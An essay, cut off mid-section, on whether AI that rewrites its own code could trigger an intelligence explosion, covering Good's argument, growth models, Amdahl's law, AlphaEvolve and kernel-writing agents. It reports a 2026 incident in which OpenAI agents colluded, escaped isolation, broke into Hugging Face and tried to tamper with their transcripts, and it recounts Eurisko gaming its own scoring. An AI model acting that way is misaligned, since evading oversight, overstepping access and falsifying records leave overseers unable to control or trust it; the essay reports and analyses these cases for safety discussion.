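# Whether AI that improves its own code could cause an intelligence explosion, and what nanotechnology would add

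## The claim and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a capable enough AI could help design a better one, and the better one could help more. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In one version, AI systems improve only the programs and training methods that produce them, while the number of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Another version adds hardware, and its most extreme form involves molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule.

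### Good's argument

The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine. The better-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

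1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to dispute. If there is room for improvement, step 3 follows from them at least once, because people designed the first such machine and it designs better than people do. Step 4 needs a further assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed, without saying so, that the design step can repeat, with the second machine building a third, the third a fourth and so on.

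Repeated improvement isn't enough to cause an explosion either. Suppose that on some scale of ability the first redesign adds 10 points, the second adds 5, and the third adds 2.5. Every machine is better than its maker and the series never ends, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Or suppose each redesign adds 10 points but takes twice as long as the one before. Good's premises hold in both cases, but neither produces an explosion. For that, each gain in ability must speed up the next round by more than the growing difficulty of the problem slows it down. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that is an empirical question, and he measured neither effect.

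He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's systems.

### Seed AI and the 2008 debate

Good's machine starts out far above human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if self-improvement began at a much lower level. He called such a system a "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that starts with minimal intelligence and improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his treatise on building a benevolent AI, has a section on the idea.

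Yudkowsky stated the mechanism most fully in late 2008, in a series of blog posts debating the economist Robin Hanson, which were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He gave the example of asking an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. People have never done this. Inventing writing and science changed what they knew and how they worked, but their brains stayed the same.

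He illustrated the difference with a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total returns grow in a straight line ($10, $20, $30), but if you reinvest it, they compound. The first case is *y = f(t)*, where something outside the system drives progress over time, and the second is *dy/dt = f(y)*, where the speed of progress depends on how far it has already gone.

Yudkowsky made clear that a closed loop of self-improvement can still die out. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be turned on itself, but it gains perhaps 50 percent once and then never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or fades depending on how many new neutrons each neutron releases. Small differences in that number compound.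 After 10,000 rounds, a reaction at 0.9994 has shrunk about 400-fold, while one at 1.0006 has grown about 400-fold.

From this, Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement would either stall or run away, since steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He expected the runaway, which he called "foom", to take weeks or hours. His evidence was mostly evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, evolution produced human brains without any visible slowdown, and those brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This is some evidence that returns don't collapse below the human level, but much weaker evidence about returns above it. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI.

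Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had already provided a good test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite its long head start and deliberate plan for self-improvement, the small team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that seeing a modern computer in advance would hardly have helped Engelbart, because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" that build up slowly across a large community of makers and users. He also objected that a mathematical model containing only two things that speed each other up will produce growth that accelerates to infinity. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, along with many things that slow them down, and they usually settle into steady exponential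 growth.

Yudkowsky was defending an explosion that is both fast and local, meaning that one project overtakes the rest of the world. Engelbart's example is good evidence against the local part but weaker evidence against speed. If progress consists of thousands of small insights, a very large workforce of AIs doing research might be well suited to finding them, provided they can work in parallel and test what they find. A software explosion spread across several large companies would contradict much less of Hanson's argument than a local one would.

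### What a modern AI system is made of

The 2008 picture of self-improving AI was a program editing its own source code. That picture doesn't fit modern AI very well, because people write only part of the system.

Engineers write the code for a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the model's ability lies in the weights, which nobody writes by hand or can read the way a programmer reads code. More ordinary code, called scaffolding,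 gives the finished model instructions, tools and a memory, and all of this runs on chips.

"Improving its own code" can mean several things. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing self-improving systems by the layer they change: the prompt, the stored memories and skills, the weights, or the scaffolding. An AI can rewrite a prompt or some scaffolding in minutes, but this leaves the weights unchanged. It can also speed up the code that does the arithmetic. This code optimisation makes the same model cheaper to run but no smarter. A deeper change usually means altering the training code or the data and then training again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. All of these gains, from faster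 code to better training methods, are called software progress, so long as they need no new chips.

Chip time, or compute, has three main uses. Training compute produces the final model. Experiment compute tests ideas, often on smaller models, before a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models, including models that do research, so it sets the size of an AI workforce. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that size for OpenAI, which has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. They assume that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. The estimate also doesn't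 measure research output, since 20 million AI researchers would still have to share the chips on which they test their ideas.

How much extra researchers speed up progress depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. If a lab's rate of progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its research staff, one percent more researchers makes progress about half a percent faster. Doubling the staff multiplies the rate by 2 to the power 0.5, or about 1.41, rather than by 1.5, because percentage increases compound. A staff a hundred times larger would make progress ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would make progress only about 2.5 times as fast.

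Molecular manufacturing would use proposed machines that position molecules precisely and could in principle build copies of themselves. Living cells are a partial precedent, since they assemble proteins from a genetic recipe and reproduce. Chips and other hardware improve more slowly than software because each advance requires years of manufacturing and construction, and factories that could build more factories might shorten that wait a great deal. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to acquire molecular manufacturing early on. Hanson replied that it was "not at all obvious" how feasible fully automated manufacturing would be without full AI first.

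### Why the speed matters

When an AI system goes wrong, people have to notice, work out why and fix the cause before anyone deploys a more capable system with the same fault. In one case from 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and outside investigators reported on it in August.

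Suppose an investigation of that kind takes ten weeks. Chan and colleagues think AI could progress at ten times today's pace after full automation, in which case those ten weeks would bring nearly two years' worth of today's progress. By the end, newer systems would long since have replaced the one under investigation. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns that people may get only one chance in a fast takeoff, so safety measures would have to work from the start. AI might speed up the investigators too. That seems most plausible where both the fault and the fix are digital, and least plausible for something like a pandemic, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to make and deliver vaccines.

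Hanson accepts the link between speed and danger but draws the opposite lesson from it. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that law, competition, social norms and politics already restrain organisations far more powerful than any individual. Those restraints would fail if one small AI project quickly outgrew the rest of the world. He thinks this unlikely, so he thinks society can mostly wait and deal with problems as they appear. In a 2022 post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he added that leading systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually. But waiting works only if institutions have time to respond. If every leading project sped up together, courts and legislatures could fall behind all of them even if no single project dominated.

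### Two positions from 2026

Chan and 21 co-authors published their paper in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They call the evidence that this would cause a software-driven explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they name several things that could prevent one: ideas getting harder to find, shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs. They also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting close. Because the stakes are high and the warning might be short, they want governments to get information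 about AI companies' automated research now and to prepare ways of slowing it down. Some of them work for those companies, which gives them unusual access to the facts and also a commercial interest in how the public sees the technology.

Zhang and colleagues are much more doubtful about present systems. They observe that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Models that critique and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, depends on external benchmarks. To explain this, they draw on the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below some critical level of complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. They hypothesize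 that sustained self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that a system must be able to form and use an adequate description of its own workings to cross it. They find no evidence that current language models can do this.

This may be the wrong requirement. Human researchers have improved AI models for years without a complete description of the models, let alone of their own brains. They try a change, train the model, and see whether the scores go up. AI systems working on a successor could do the same, and much of the levelling off that Zhang and colleagues cite comes from models revising their answers without such a check. Their point about benchmarks is harder to dismiss, because people still design most of the tests used to judge whether a self-improving system has improved. While that remains true, the loop can go no faster than people can write useful tests.

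## Decide what would count as an intelligence explosion

People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen often have different events in mind. Three definitions are common:

- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up, even with no growth in the number of human researchers or chips.
- Infinity in finite time: the curve of AI capability becomes vertical at some date, having passed every finite level before then.
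- Compression: several years of progress, at the pace people were used to, happen within one year.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and treat self-sustaining acceleration as a separate possibility. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also uses this definition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained acceleration, but mentions infinity as another reasonable definition. Chan and colleagues worry about compression, in which AI progresses at ten times today's pace. An economist who uses the infinity definition could therefore expect a decade of progress in a year without expecting an intelligence explosion.

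### The growth condition

Economists have a standard model of research that gets harder as it goes on, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a lab learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, what it takes to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

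Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If research effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. With β at 0.5, for example, it halves when efficiency quadruples.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software gains make AI models twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

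rate of improvement = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent 1+λ−β is the total elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by one percent. If it is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential, and above 1 it accelerates. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

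| Total elasticity | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | about 15 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | about 28 months |

The eleventh doubling would take four years in the top row and about three weeks in the bottom one.

Acceleration therefore requires λ to be larger than β. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1, and much of the argument about software explosions is over its value. This ratio is easy to confuse with the total elasticity, especially since Toby Ord uses the letter r for the total elasticity. The two cross 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.25 but the total elasticity is only 1.1, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Mistaking 1.25 for the elasticity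 would give 0.84.

In the top row, AI does all the research, but Good's explosion never happens because each improvement enlarges the AI workforce too little to keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems.

The model counts additional AI researchers but doesn't allow for smarter ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

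### Speed and acceleration

A feedback loop that weakens over time can still produce several years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months when automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast, and the next doubling takes about three weeks. If β is 0.8, the total elasticity is 0.7 and progress immediately begins to slow. Even so, efficiency doubles about eight times in the first year, which would have taken nearly four years at the old pace. It doubles about three times in the second year and fewer than two in the third, which is slower than before automation.

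Progress can also accelerate without end in the model but do so slowly. With a total elasticity of 1.05, each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Progress would become ten times as fast only after 66 doublings, when software would be about 70 billion billion times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency would probably hit some physical limit long before that.

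For safety, compression matters most, because it determines how much time people have to react. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion without changing the shape of the curve. Self-sustaining acceleration matters mainly because it affects how long the compression lasts and whether it gets worse.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from acceleration with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares how much a small improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder that research has become. The effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number, so a lab can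 be moving very fast and still be below the threshold.

A loop can also be above the threshold without anyone noticing. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued against an intelligence explosion partly because charts of AI progress up to 2025 showed no sudden upward bend. The lack of a bend is good evidence that no dramatic compression had happened by then. But Burtsev finds that a loop just above the threshold at first looks much like ordinary progress, so it is weaker evidence about whether a self-amplifying loop had begun.

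Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold even if no single company has. One lab's advance improves the tools of a second lab, whose work helps a third, and some of the benefit returns to the first. Someone measuring progress inside only one company could miss this.

### Why infinity is a poor test

In the Jones model, any total elasticity above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. In the bottom row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 32 months. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a similar case in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the computers they were improving, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years.

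Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and shows that it depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If designing and training a better model always takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large each one is. Progress could still accelerate. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

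Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He suggests that progress might then speed up as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter, and eventually level off. This could compress an enormous amount of progress into a short time and still fail the infinity test. Someone who says "there will be no singularity" may therefore be right about the mathematics, but that is little reassurance about the next few years.

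### Temporary spurts

The table assumes that the total elasticity is constant, but the elasticity may well fall as AI uses up the improvements it is best at making. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose the cost of training a model is split evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the total cost by a quarter, and doubling it again saves another eighth of the original cost. The total can never fall below half the original cost, so overall efficiency can at most double.

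A spurt can also end because a process is already close to perfect. If a piece of code uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Burtsev applies the same idea to a whole approach to AI, where research gets harder as the approach nears its limits, until the loop drops back below the threshold. A new approach could raise the limits and start another spurt.

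This makes early measurements hard to interpret. An elasticity above 1 this year would be evidence for an explosion, but it wouldn't show how many doublings the loop could sustain. Ord adds that an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion later, because the returns could improve.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most developed philosophical case against an explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level, but he disputes the assumption about growth. In the version he criticises, the intelligence of AI systems must keep growing at an accelerating rate until they far surpass us, perhaps by as much as we surpass mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months,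 and reaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad thinks claims of an intelligence explosion need unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

One of his main reasons for expecting AI to slow down is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather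 than the people working on them.

Thorstad also finds the positive case weak. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers defended Good's argument by proposing that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have done what he did. I can't see a good answer to this.

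The point about ideas getting harder to find is weaker than it looks, however, because the Jones model already includes it as β. Each doubling can be harder than the last and still come sooner if the workforce grows fast enough. Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates this. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold, or about 15 percent per doubling. If every doubling had also doubled the effective number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. It didn't, because people did the research and better chips don't produce more people. Returns in AI software could be much worse than in chips, so the example doesn't prove that an explosion will happen, but it does show that falling research productivity doesn't rule one out.

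This reply assumes that running twice as many copies of an AI doubles research effort. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, answered Thorstad and other critics, and the assumption came up in an online discussion of the paper. Kirk-Giannini imagined copying an excellent researcher called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that hired more people would gradually have to accept less talented applicants. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people. Both effects seem real to me. A few hundred copies given different problems might well be worth a few hundred researchers, but it's much less obvious that the same would hold for millions.

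Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. I think this is the best response to Thorstad. His argument works well against the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, but much less well against the claim that several years of progress could be compressed into one. Progress could fade as he expects and still amount to four years' worth in the first year.

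### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of these tests require a measure of intelligence, but people don't agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it. The choice of scale can affect whether progress seems to be accelerating. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in these ratings, and takes this as a sign that intelligence grows slowly. Ord points out that, because the scale is logarithmic, one could equally say that chess programs have improved exponentially.

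Percentage scores cause the opposite problem. El Louadi found that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold. Since no model can score above 100 percent, the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top. A measure without a ceiling can mislead too. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen to 100 percent.

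The usual reply is to measure resources instead of intelligence. Halving the number of chips, or the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, means the same thing under any theory of intelligence. Burtsev defines research capability roughly in terms of that cost. The software loop requires AI systems that can do AI research and become cheaper or better at it, not a single quantity called intelligence. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is meaningless, but it leaves open what such systems could do outside AI research.

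### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues split AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to accelerate for the loop to sustain itself. Timing a piece of code shows within seconds whether an AI's rewrite made it faster, but finding out whether a company's new strategy works might take years. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a program can check, and Ord warns that even unlimited computing power might not produce the same gains on tasks without such a check.

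In that case, efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities slowed down. If each doubling of efficiency takes 19 percent less time than the last, as in the bottom row of the table, but adds 25 percent less to an AI's broader abilities, the loop accelerates while those abilities improve about 8 percent more slowly with each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They suggest it might solve old problems in mathematics and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in messier fields.

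Improvement in ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee an accelerating loop of self-improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better AI agents through a training procedure that itself never improves. A rising score on office work or customer service is therefore weak evidence of such a loop. A better test would be to give successive models the same AI research problem and computing budget, and see whether each one produces a larger improvement than the last.

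The division between narrow and broad may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to optimise algorithms could find ways for AI to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning after release. Either could quickly help AI in fields where data is scarce and answers are hard to check.

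## See what AI has gained by rewriting code

Taken literally, an AI system that improves its own code rewrites the programs that train and run it, and changes nothing else. This code optimisation is one of four kinds of gain that need no new chips:

- Faster code does the same computation in less time.
- Better training methods get more ability out of the same amount of computation, for example by adjusting the weights more effectively after each error.
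- Better data and practice tasks give a model more useful material to learn from. Liu and colleagues mention Absolute Zero, a system that generates its own reasoning problems and checks the answers by running code.
- Better tools around an unchanged model let it do more with the ability it already has.

AI has produced gains of all four kinds. Faster code is the easiest to measure, and also has the firmest limit.

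### How much speed neglected code can waste

In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for an MIT course, Leiserson (2018) made a simple program faster one step at a time. The program multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a server with 18 processor cores. Every version does the same 137 billion arithmetic operations.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Total speed-up | Share of the server's peak speed |
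|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all 18 cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.74 | about 12,100 | about 9% |

None of these steps needed new mathematics. Reordering the loops made the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The compiler step changed a single setting. The last step divided the grids into blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fastest memory while the program worked on them. The program took 1.74 seconds with blocks 32 numbers wide, as shown in the table, but 6.74 seconds with blocks 4 wide.

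A six-hour job now takes less than two seconds, but such speedups can't continue for long. The server's peak speed is 836 billion operations a second, so no program that does all 137 billion operations can finish in under 0.16 seconds. The Python version could double in speed about 17 times before reaching that limit. The steps in the table account for nearly 14 of those doublings, leaving a further tenfold gain at most.

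Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that better software, algorithms and chip designs are the most promising source of computing speed now that transistors can't shrink much further. They expected the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

### Why the gains run out

AI companies spend so much on training that their engineers have already tuned the code that matters most, so an AI system that optimises it starts near the bottom of Leiserson's table. Suppose the code that trains and runs a company's models runs at an average of 40 percent of its chips' maximum speed. Perfect code would run 2.5 times as fast, equivalent to having 2.5 times as many chips. If AI did all the research, and progress had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research effort, progress would become about 1.6 times as fast. Further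 rewriting could not speed it up any more, because the code would already be as fast as the chips allow.

Most real gains are smaller still, because an improvement usually affects only part of the work. Suppose one piece of code takes 30 hours of a 100-hour training run, and an AI system makes that code twice as fast. The whole run then takes 85 hours, which makes it 1.18 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the other 70 hours would remain, and the run would be only 1.43 times as fast as it was originally.

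The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a piece of code takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The two limits can also combine. If the 30-hour piece already ran at half the chip's peak speed, its speed could double only once, and 1.18 would be the most anyone could get from it.

Both limits assume that the computation stays the same. A training method that needs half as many operations avoids both, so they restrict code optimisation far more than software progress as a whole. New chips and model designs also bring new code that nobody has tuned yet. Code optimisation could therefore keep producing gains for years, but each new round would depend on progress outside code optimisation.

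### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI system speeding up its own training. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind coding agent built on the company's Gemini language models. A person gives it a program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program, the evaluator, to score each attempt. Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator tests them, and a database stores a varied set of good attempts to include in later prompts.

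One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve could change only the rule for dividing the work into blocks, the same choice that made such a difference in Leiserson's lecture. The evaluator measured running time on Google's own AI chips. The researchers then tested the new rule on matrix sizes not used in the search, to check that it worked generally. According to the *AlphaEvolve* paper, the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

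Amdahl's law explains the gap between those two numbers. If a 23 percent speed-up of the kernel cut total training time by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken only about 5 percent of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5 percent.

A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is a very small step towards an intelligence explosion. If AlphaEvolve found another 1 percent every month, training efficiency would take nearly six years to double. By comparison, what it takes to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is equivalent to efficiency doubling about every nine months.

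AlphaEvolve's other results on well-tuned systems were also modest. It sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in language models, by 32 percent. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, a saving of about 2 percent and the first improvement in 56 years.

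The time saved for engineers may matter more. According to the paper, the kernel work took days instead of several months, although the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares the days with weeks. The paper calls the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and estimates that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. It suggests training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, which would probably make the next AlphaEvolve better too. That loop would be stronger than the one from faster kernels, but it would work through better training data. The main limitation is that AlphaEvolve needs problems where a program can score the answer.

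A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported much larger gains for other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran some of its models about four times as fast. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training. The most likely explanation for the larger gains is that Google had already tuned its own code more thoroughly, though companies also tend to publicise their best cases.

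Slides from a talk published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, include weaker results. On two tasks that involved writing rules for a compiler, AlphaEvolve started well behind engineers' rules and ended roughly level with them. On a third, preliminary results were 7 percent better.

### Newer results on kernels

Several later systems have AI agents write kernels, and their results depend heavily on what the kernels are compared with. *JAXBench* (2026) compares AI-written kernels with the code that Google's standard compiler produces. On five kernels, the best speed-ups ranged from 1.4 times for a simple operation to 9.6 times for a less common one, with 4.5 times for attention. AlphaEvolve's 32 percent speed-up for attention was over a kernel that engineers had already tuned, though on different chips.

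JAXBench also shows how much the agents depend on feedback. When the model made up to 144 separate attempts without learning from earlier ones, it produced a working kernel for only one of the five operations. It produced working kernels for all five, with an average speed-up of 3.8 times, when it could revise its attempts and had extra information about the task.

*KernelEvolve* (2025), from Meta, reports that most configurations of one kernel became 1.2 to 2 times as fast, and that development took hours instead of weeks. *KernelFoundry* (2026) averaged speed-ups of 1.24 times on one set of tasks and 2.1 times on another, for about $5.70 per kernel. Earlier AI-written kernels averaged 1.01 and 1.61 times on the same machines, so the agents are improving. Further work on the same kernel tends to add less. In *CAKE* (2026), one AI-written kernel averaged 1.27 times the speed of its baseline,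 and a follow-up raised this to 1.33.

These systems make expert tuning cheap and quick. This helps when a company needs thousands of kernels for several kinds of chip, but it moves code closer to its performance limit without raising that limit.

### Eurisko

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that could change its own methods, at Stanford. Eurisko worked by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored them in the same form as the concepts it studied, so it could use some heuristics to rewrite others. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something useful.

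Eurisko's most famous success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat entered its fleets in a national tournament in 1981 and won, then won again the next year under changed rules. He regularly reviewed the program's results and steered it, and gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win.

Its scoring system had a serious weakness. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. He had to step in to stop such exploits.

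Eurisko eventually stopped making useful discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced much of the success of its predecessor, AM, to the programming language AM used. AM's concepts were short programs, and small changes to them often produced meaningful mathematics. As the concepts grew longer, the same kind of change mostly produced nonsense. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades building a database of it called Cyc. Language models now have a great deal of that knowledge, so Eurisko's failure is weak evidence about them, but the problem with its scoring is more relevant today.

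### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

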